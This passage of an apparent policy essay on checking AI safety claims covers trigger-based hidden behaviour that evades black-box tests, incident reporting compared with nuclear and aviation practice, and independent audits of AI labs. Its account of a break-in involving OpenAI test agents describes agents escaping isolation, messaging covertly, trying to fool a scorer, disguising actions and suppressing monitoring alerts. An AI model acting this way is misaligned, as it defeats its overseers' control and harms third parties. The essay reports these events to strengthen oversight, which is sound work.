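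Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, quantifies a version of this argument. Suppose a model misbehaves only in response to a trigger that appears in a fraction *ε* of test questions. Testers need about 3/*ε* random questions, the same figure as in the zero-failure bound, to have a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once. If the trigger appears once in a million questions, they need three million. In the worst case, testers who choose each question based on earlier answers may do no better, and with 100,000 questions they would have at most a 10% chance of hitting the trigger. If testers miss a trigger that is common in real use, they will badly underestimate the danger.

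The mathematics is sound, but it describes a model that shows no sign of its hidden behavior until the trigger appears. The *AuditBench* agents often succeeded after a short investigation because real models tend to show such signs earlier. Planted-fault tests measure how often audits detect hidden behavior, so evaluators can estimate the probability that a model has it, even though they can't prove that it doesn't. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that models without one always pass the audit. If the model passes an audit with a detection rate of 35.5%, the evaluator should lower that estimate to 6.7%. With a detection rate of 58%, it falls to 4.5%, and with 86%, to 1.5%.

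Defenders of behavioural testing say that aviation and medicine rely on probabilities like these. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers in those fields understand how their products fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the possible failures. The detection rate also applies only to the kinds of concealment that testers have managed to build, and a more capable model might conceal things better.

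The main reply to the fragility argument comes from methods that examine a model's internals, where a concealed objective might leave traces that don't appear in its behaviour. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, a recent example, uses two copies of a model. One translates the target's internal activity into ordinary text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the text has to carry information about the activity. In the rerun of the Marks experiment, automated auditors without access to the training data found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time with this tool, compared with less than 3% with the older tools.

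Results from the tool also support the worry about behavioural tests. In one test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, signs that the model suspected a test appeared in the translated text 16% of the time, although the model never said so. In ordinary use by customers, the figure was less than 1%.

But the translations sometimes include invented details. A reader can check a false statement about a document, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. The AI Security Institute found that internal methods helped to identify sandbagging but were fragile and easily confused. To learn how often such a method errs, researchers have to test it on models whose hidden properties they already know, usually models with planted faults. The doubts about whether planted faults are realistic therefore apply to internal methods too.

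Outsiders can rarely use these methods anyway. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) notes that external auditors of an unreleased model are usually in the same position as the team that failed in the Marks experiment.

Seth and Sankarapu concede that evidence from a model's internals could also become fragile, while looking more scientific. They propose a voluntary trial that combines three kinds of evidence: a detector that reads the model's internal activity, an experiment that disables the parts thought to cause a behaviour, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. Someone other than the developer would set the minimum pass marks in advance, and the verifier would publish the result even if the checks failed. They also list findings that would change their minds, including evidence that behavioural tests routinely catch hidden objectives before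 release without help from internals.

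## Incident records and near misses

Real incidents can expose weaknesses that no tester thought to plant. Near misses, events that could have led to serious harm but did not, can do the same and are usually much more common than accidents.

### From a report to evidence

Before anyone can use an incident to evaluate a safeguard, somebody has to notice the incident and report it. Analysts then classify it by type and severity so they can compare it with others. Finally, investigators reconstruct what happened and ask whether each safeguard that should have stopped it was needed and whether it worked.

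If an AI agent escapes from its test environment and a monitoring system shuts it down, the escape counts against the test environment and in favour of the monitor. If the agent stops only because its time runs out, the escape counts against both. Readers of a database that lists each case as "one escape" can't tell them apart.

Investigators can also check whether the system had recently passed an audit or received a certificate, and whether the auditors had examined the part that failed. This is one of the few ways to discover a violation that an auditor missed.

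### Estimating how close an accident came

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learns from near misses at nuclear plants through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. It set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). For each serious event, analysts take the failures that occurred as given and estimate the probability that the reactor core would have been damaged.

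The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) distinguishes two cases. If something disturbed the plant, such as a power cut, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that disturbance. If equipment was broken but nothing else happened, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. A fault counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million. For disturbances, the threshold varies by plant and can be well above that, as at the Waterford plant, where it is 18 in a million. In both cases, an event counts as a significant precursor if the result is at least 1 in 1,000.

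The law requires plant operators to report certain events, and a contractor screens out about 85% of the reports as minor. If a simpler check can't rule out one of the remaining events, analysts adjust a computer model of the plant to match it. A second analyst reviews the work, and the operator has 30 days to comment on any event classed as a precursor.

Analysts also look for faults that overlapped without anyone realising. If one of a plant's two backup generators fails its monthly test, it may have been broken since the previous test. If the other was out for maintenance for five days that month, the plant may have had no working backup during that time.

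Even a mature system with a legal duty to report doesn't capture every event. US nuclear plant operators filed 165 event reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Analysts examined 24 events from these reports and found nine accident precursors. A tenth came from an inspection, because the operator had not filed an event report for it.

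### A storm in Iowa

On 10 August 2020 a windstorm hit the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa and damaged all six of its outside power sources. A reactor needs cooling after it shuts down, and most of the cooling equipment needs electricity. The plant's two emergency diesel generators, which had started 14 minutes earlier when the grid became unstable, supplied power instead.

Debris then clogged a strainer in the water supply that cooled one generator, so operators opened a bypass. Both generators kept running, and outside power returned after about 25 hours. Inspectors found no violations of more than minor significance.

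To estimate how close this came to an accident, analysts set the probability of losing outside power to 1 and marked the strainer as clogged and a fire pump as out of service for maintenance. They kept ordinary failure rates for most other equipment, including the generators that had worked. The NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) gives a mean core damage probability of 8 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 1,250, with a 90% range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. In the most likely route to core damage, both generators would have failed, followed by both main high-pressure pumps that do not need the generators.

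The estimate depends heavily on a few assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Mean probability of core damage |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,250 |
| The cooled generator is twice as likely to fail while running | About 1 in 670 |
| Staff are five times as likely to make mistakes with the portable backup equipment | About 1 in 530 |
| No credit for the portable backup equipment | About 1 in 130 |

Any of these changes would have made the storm a significant precursor. American plants acquired the portable pumps and generators after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Duane Arnold's staff never had to move theirs that day, but the analysis showed that the equipment cut the risk about tenfold. Nobody could have learned this from a record of what happened. The NRC then sent the findings to the rest of the industry.

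This method extracts much more information from a decade without accidents than counting accidents does. By the zero-failure bound, ten years without core damage at American plants show with 95% confidence only that such accidents happen less than three times a decade. The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. From the NRC's figures, their probabilities of core damage add up to between 1 and 3 in 1,000, roughly a thousand times lower than the bound. Two of the precursors, including the Iowa storm, made up about 65% of the total risk.

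The lower figure is only as reliable as the models behind it, while the bound assumes very little. Analysts can't assign a probability to a route to disaster that their model omits, and some of the NRC's models omitted earthquakes until the end of 2017. AI governance is worse off because there is no agreed model of how an escaped agent or a missed violation would lead to catastrophe, let alone failure rates for each step. Investigators could still use the first half of the method by listing which safeguards failed, which remained, and whether the remaining ones had ever been tested.

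### Why aviation protects people who report

Nuclear operators have to report near misses, but in aviation many are known only to the people who made the mistake. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an air traffic clearance. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

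The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the following year. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to the database. The FAA also agreed to waive fines and suspensions for people who report a violation within ten days, provided it was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident. The system has received more than two million reports.

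This immunity encourages reporting most when somebody else might discover the mistake. A pilot who suspects that a controller noticed a mistake has a good reason to file a report, while one who is certain that nobody saw it gains little from the immunity.

Legal protection for people who report their errors can greatly increase reporting. In 2001 Denmark changed its law to protect air traffic controllers who did so, and reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The rise reflected a greater willingness to report rather than a sixtyfold increase in danger.

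### What AI has so far

Several public databases collect AI incidents. The AI Incident Database opened in 2020 and has catalogued more than 1,000. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers cases automatically from the news. Both mainly cover events that journalists or victims can see, such as deepfake scams and wrongful arrests, so they contain little about what happens inside AI companies.

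Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Stolen model weights or loss of control over a model count only if someone is hurt or killed. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

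The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which most of the leading companies have signed, sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Like the California law, the Act mostly covers harm that has already happened, so the kind of precursor recorded in the nuclear industry would often fall outside it.

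The public has learned very little from these laws so far. California keeps individual reports confidential and does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. The EU doesn't require its AI Office to publish the reports it receives. The United States has no general federal reporting duty, and after the break-in described below, Representative Suhas Subramanyam complained that he could not know whether it was unprecedented because reporting was still voluntary (The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*).

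Most of the useful information has come from outside reviews and companies' own disclosures. A METR review published in May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI deliberately acted against their users' intentions (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). In July, Anthropic said that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during badly configured tests (The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

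### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Agents taking the test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test's developers estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and many found that they could leave messages for each other through an internal service for installing software.

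OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but both barriers failed. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* describes how agents had been leaving each other notes through the same service since May. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it in early July, but agents found another way to use it on 8 July. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

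Another safeguard wasn't in use because OpenAI had reduced its usual protections to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the incident. That may well be true, but nobody tested those guardrails in these conditions.

Hugging Face itself noticed the intrusion. Its security system uses language models to separate important signals from routine activity, and linking those signals exposed the attack (SecurityBrief UK). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system was responsible, and OpenAI said five days later that the agents were its own.

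A precursor analyst would also ask what ended the attack. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. By then a large share of the agents had already stopped, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, and METR doesn't know why. Unless a safeguard stopped them, the attack ended partly by luck.

### What METR's investigation could establish

OpenAI let three researchers from AI safety groups, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work in its offices for a total of six days. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

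The investigation also changed the explanation of the incident. OpenAI had initially said the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. After reading the agents' recorded reasoning, METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. A company that accepted the first explanation might have locked away the solutions and left the incentive to cheat in place.

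To test how complete their records were, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that their set of agents accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. They were less sure that the records were accurate. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had disguised. All the cases they found were small and obvious experiments, but a skilful forgery would be harder to find.

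There was far too much material for people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made errors that the researchers took some time to catch, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR saw no sign that the analysing agents lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

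The largest gaps came from the terms of the investigation. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Those questions did not cover whether the safeguards were effective, how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The investigation therefore explains what the agents did much better than it explains why the controls failed, which is what someone relying on a safeguard most needs to know.

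OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the only important removals are those noted in the text. METR acknowledged that, while drafting and editing, its staff kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, although they stand by their conclusions. But OpenAI invited METR back twice and increased the number of transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300 after METR pointed out gaps.

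### What changed afterwards

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on new models for two weeks. When it resumed, it kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones (The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*). It tightened the security of its research systems and extended its monitoring, which now adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers (Virtualization Review's *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach* (2026)). In November it agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company.

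These are substantial changes, but nobody outside OpenAI has shown that they work. In early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The new controls may have been weak, or OpenAI may have become better at finding weaknesses, and probably both are partly true.

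California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because the company knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight (the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). He wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

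CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta also called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The case could produce better evidence than METR could gather, since a court can compel a company to hand over documents about its safeguards and the warnings it received. But other companies will see California using OpenAI's own count against it, and may keep less thorough records. Aviation's compromise would help. A state could protect companies that promptly report an escape they have contained, and still punish those whose agents break into someone else's systems. OpenAI would not have qualified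 for protection over Hugging Face, but it might have for some of the other 80.

### What the numbers can and cannot show

METR counted 44 incidents at four companies by May, and by November OpenAI alone had reported more than 80. It would be a mistake to conclude that AI agents had become several times more dangerous, because METR and OpenAI may have counted different things and searched with different amounts of effort. The number of reports is a product of four quantities:

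reports = activity × incident rate × share noticed × share reported

Suppose a company has 100 incidents in one year, notices 20% of them and reports every one it notices. The next year it improves both its controls and its monitoring, so it has 50 incidents and notices 60% of them. Its reports rise from 20 to 30 although incidents have halved, so a regulator who punished the company for the increase would be punishing it for better monitoring.

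Incident records also often omit how much activity they cover. Eighty losses of control would be alarming in 1,000 test runs and much less so in ten million, but the public doesn't know how many runs OpenAI carried out. In the experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 used the main message board. Nuclear regulators avoid this problem because they know how many reactors are running and for how long. AI companies could similarly report agent-hours, though the incident rate for writing emails would be a poor guide to the rate for hacking tests.

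The share of incidents that a monitor notices is harder to measure, but two separate searches can give an estimate. Suppose a company's monitor logs 60 incidents, and outside reviewers who search the same records without seeing the log find 40, of which 30 are also in the log. The monitor caught 30 of the reviewers' 40, or 75%, so the total is about 60 / 0.75 = 80. Together, the searches found 70 different incidents, which leaves about ten that nobody found.

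The calculation assumes that an incident one search misses is no harder for the other to find. In practice, both searches will tend to catch the obvious incidents and miss the subtle ones, so the real total is probably higher than the estimate. If agents have altered the records that both searches use, neither may find anything. Reviewers should therefore use at least one source that the agents cannot access, such as network logs kept by another company.

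The ratio of minor to serious reports and the share of incidents that outsiders notice first are both harder to misread than the total. Serious incidents are difficult to hide, so if minor reports rise while serious ones stay level, people are probably reporting more of them. A company that finds nearly all its own incidents within hours has some evidence that its monitoring works, even if there are many. In the Hugging Face case, the victim detected the attack, and the warning signs at OpenAI went back to May.

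## Independent audits and who checks the auditors

METR came to OpenAI after an incident, whereas regular audits would bring outsiders into AI companies before anything goes wrong. But people who can't judge an AI company for themselves usually can't judge its auditor either.

### One audit from claim to publication

In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, and concluded that the risk of the model automating research was very low. A model that could do AI research might help build its successors faster than anyone could check them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* traced the claim mainly to a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, which the company was relying on because most of its tests of independent work had become too easy for its models.

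This is weak evidence. Even if all 16 had given the same answer, up to 17% of similar staff could still disagree under the zero-failure bound. The survey also measured employees' opinions of a model their employer sells.

Anthropic published another risk report in August, and this time METR had much deeper access. METR saw a private version of the report, and its staff spent eleven weeks at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

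METR then measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. That range is wider than the confidence interval, so the choice of method affected the result at least as much as chance did.

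METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as in the previous period, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration, which readers of that version could not have discovered on their own.

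Publication was the weakest step. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details would show other developers how to go faster.

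He may well be right. Outsiders then have METR's word instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement, but they still lack evidence they can check. A government agency or a second evaluator could read the unredacted report and confirm that the conclusions follow from it, without revealing the details to competitors.

Some evaluators doubt that "audit" is the right word yet. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The objection is strong for claims about overall risk, where METR had no agreed rule for how much acceleration is too much. It is weaker for factual claims, such as whether a company ran the tests it reported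 or followed its own release procedure.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits vary widely in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose labeling each one with whichever of their four AI Assurance Levels it meets.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors can detect | What can still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and paperwork | Any deliberate concealment; undisclosed systems |
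| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, decision records, interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years; full access to every model and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties |
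| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion methods that the designers have never thought of |

At level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor could add that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure.

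Level 2 auditors check samples, so they assume that the sample represents the rest. If a company has misreported 10 of its 200 internal tests and the auditors repeat 20 chosen at random, they have about a 66% chance of repeating at least one of the ten. They cannot select a test that the company left off the list, much as nuclear inspectors could not sample a building that Iraq had not declared.

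The top two levels, which Brundage and colleagues judged not yet feasible, are meant to close that gap. Level 3 auditors would need records that prove what a company's chips were doing, along with automatic monitoring that detects undisclosed training. Level 4 adds several audit teams that share no tools or suppliers, and checks on the hardware itself, including destroying sample chips to look for tampering. Researchers are still developing much of this technology. Level 3 also requires a body that reads unredacted reports and can inspect the audit, and funding that doesn't come from the audited company, neither of which is in place yet. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

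Money is probably not the main obstacle to audits. Very uncertain estimates put the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the top levels. Those are small sums for companies that hope for trillion-dollar valuations.

METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic look roughly like level 2. They were enough to expose an understatement in a public report, but probably not a determined effort to deceive.

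One limitation of the levels is that they rank audits by their inputs rather than their results. Nobody has measured how often a level 2 audit catches a real violation, so the middle column of the table shows what experts expect. Planted-fault tests could replace those expectations with measured detection rates.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Evaluators used to work mostly from outside and on the company's terms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) complain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often got limited access and information, and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

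After the Hugging Face break-in, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company with access to its internal systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that these assessors should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI agreed within days. But in negotiations as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

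Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR would have employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training.

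| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six staff | Apollo: six staff for four months; Transluce: six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, data and records, within a scope agreed for each assessor |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo may talk to staff OpenAI has approved, and may ask for others |
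| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can object publicly | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion; Apollo can explain the effect |

METR refuses payment from both companies. It is funded by donations, has taken no funding from AI companies and does not accept gifts from employees of the leading ones, though it uses large amounts of free computing on their models. Goodfire's independence is harder to assess. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work for OpenAI, because the main audience for its findings is OpenAI's researchers. But he also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which a firm eager to please OpenAI probably would not have done.

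Anthropic's terms are more generous, but they apply only to METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, starts in this tier. SecureBio's own rules bar developers from redacting results to hide unfavourable findings, so it would at least dispute an attempt to do so.

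Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its embedded assessors to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Regulators send bank examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR. Even examiners sent by a regulator can grow too close to the bank. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim found a culture of deference to the banks, and one employee told him that new examiners adopted it within three weeks. As a partial safeguard against this, Anthropic separates the embedded team from METR researchers who collaborate with the company on other projects.

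### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised assessors "employee-like access". Critics say the November agreements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. That rule would deter employees who have something awkward to report.

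Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assignments includes checking whether the company follows its own safety rules, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar complaints. One, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary, given what Altman had already promised. Another, Tomek Korbak, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Both had left on bad terms, but they had seen the negotiations or worked with evaluators, and the published terms largely support their accounts.

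OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said assessors would get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

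The critics are right about the wording of the pledge, since an employee of OpenAI can read Slack and talk to colleagues without asking the company first. OpenAI has a better case that the agreements are useful. Apollo will test four specific claims, including that OpenAI would be able to detect a model's reasoning about subversion. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, feasibility or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable. With enough data, a narrow question can get a firmer answer than a broad one, but a narrow scope mostly prevents assessors from finding problems that nobody had thought to ask about.

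An earlier pilot also gives some reason to expect audits to produce results. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI reported fixing them, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

### What the accord and California's laws add

OpenAI says its agreements support its commitments under September's White House accord. Trump has called the one-page accord "morally binding". It includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but has no rules on how evaluators should work, so a company could satisfy that measure with six staff who have employee-like access or with a narrow review lasting a few weeks.

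Evaluators have proposed their own conditions for audits. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR has separately asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication. These conditions are sensible, but evaluators eager for access may accept weaker ones.

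California has gone further with its new laws on evaluators and on verification organisations, private bodies that check AI systems. A registry can help customers identify evaluators, but to show which ones are competent, the state would also have to test them before listing them and remove those who do poor work.

### New York's hiring audits

Under a rule New York City has enforced since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to help choose staff must get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

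The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

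Few employers published anything. Lucas Wright and colleagues at Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in 2024. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do. An employer without a published audit might have no such tool, might have decided its tool did not count, or might be ignoring the law, and outsiders cannot tell which. An employer with a poor ratio also had a reason to decide that the law did not apply, because publishing the figure might invite a lawsuit.

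The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department relied mostly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain if they don't know that software rejected them, and three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right office. The department had also examined 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

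If all 17 were real and included the one the department found, the department caught about 6% of them. This is one of the few detection rates available for any kind of AI oversight. It measures how well officials checked whether companies had complied. New York had a law and auditors, but hardly anyone was checking that companies used the auditors. The rate doesn't measure the auditors' accuracy, and their calculations may have been perfectly sound.

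A law for the largest AI developers would avoid part of this problem. These companies are few and well known, so none could quietly decide that the law didn't apply to it. They could still choose which of their systems and projects to show the auditor.

### Enron's auditor and the rating agencies

Financial auditing has had more than a century to solve these problems, yet it failed badly at Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms.

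Andersen, Enron's auditor, had both access and expertise. Its staff had permanent offices in Enron's Houston headquarters, and Carl Bass, one of its in-house specialists on accounting standards, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Andersen took Bass off the account after Enron complained about him. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. When Andersen's partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep such a risky client, they noted that the fees might reach $100 million a year and decided to keep it.

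Andersen does not appear to have been an unusually bad firm. Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey compared how often large companies had to correct their published accounts, and found that Andersen's clients did so no more often than those of its main rivals. Other researchers have looked for a general link between consulting fees and lenient audits, with mixed results. Enron therefore shows that dependence on a client can compromise a good auditor, but not how often this happens. It is also a warning about embedded assessors, because people who share an office with a company for years may come to see its problems as their own.

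Credit rating agencies failed on a larger scale. According to the official American inquiry into the financial crisis, Moody's gave its highest rating, triple-A, to an average of 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and it later downgraded 83% of that year's triple-A mortgage securities. Honest mistakes about house prices explain only some of this failure. John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang studied 916 packages of debt and found that a leading agency had often given the top rating to a larger share of a package than its own main model supported. The packages with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades.

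Who paid the credit rating agencies seems to have affected their ratings. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while its rival Standard & Poor's still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that Standard & Poor's rated them lower. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's also began charging companies in 1974. The comparison can't prove which agency was right, because investors may have wanted ratings that were too harsh.

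### Competing auditors or licensed ones

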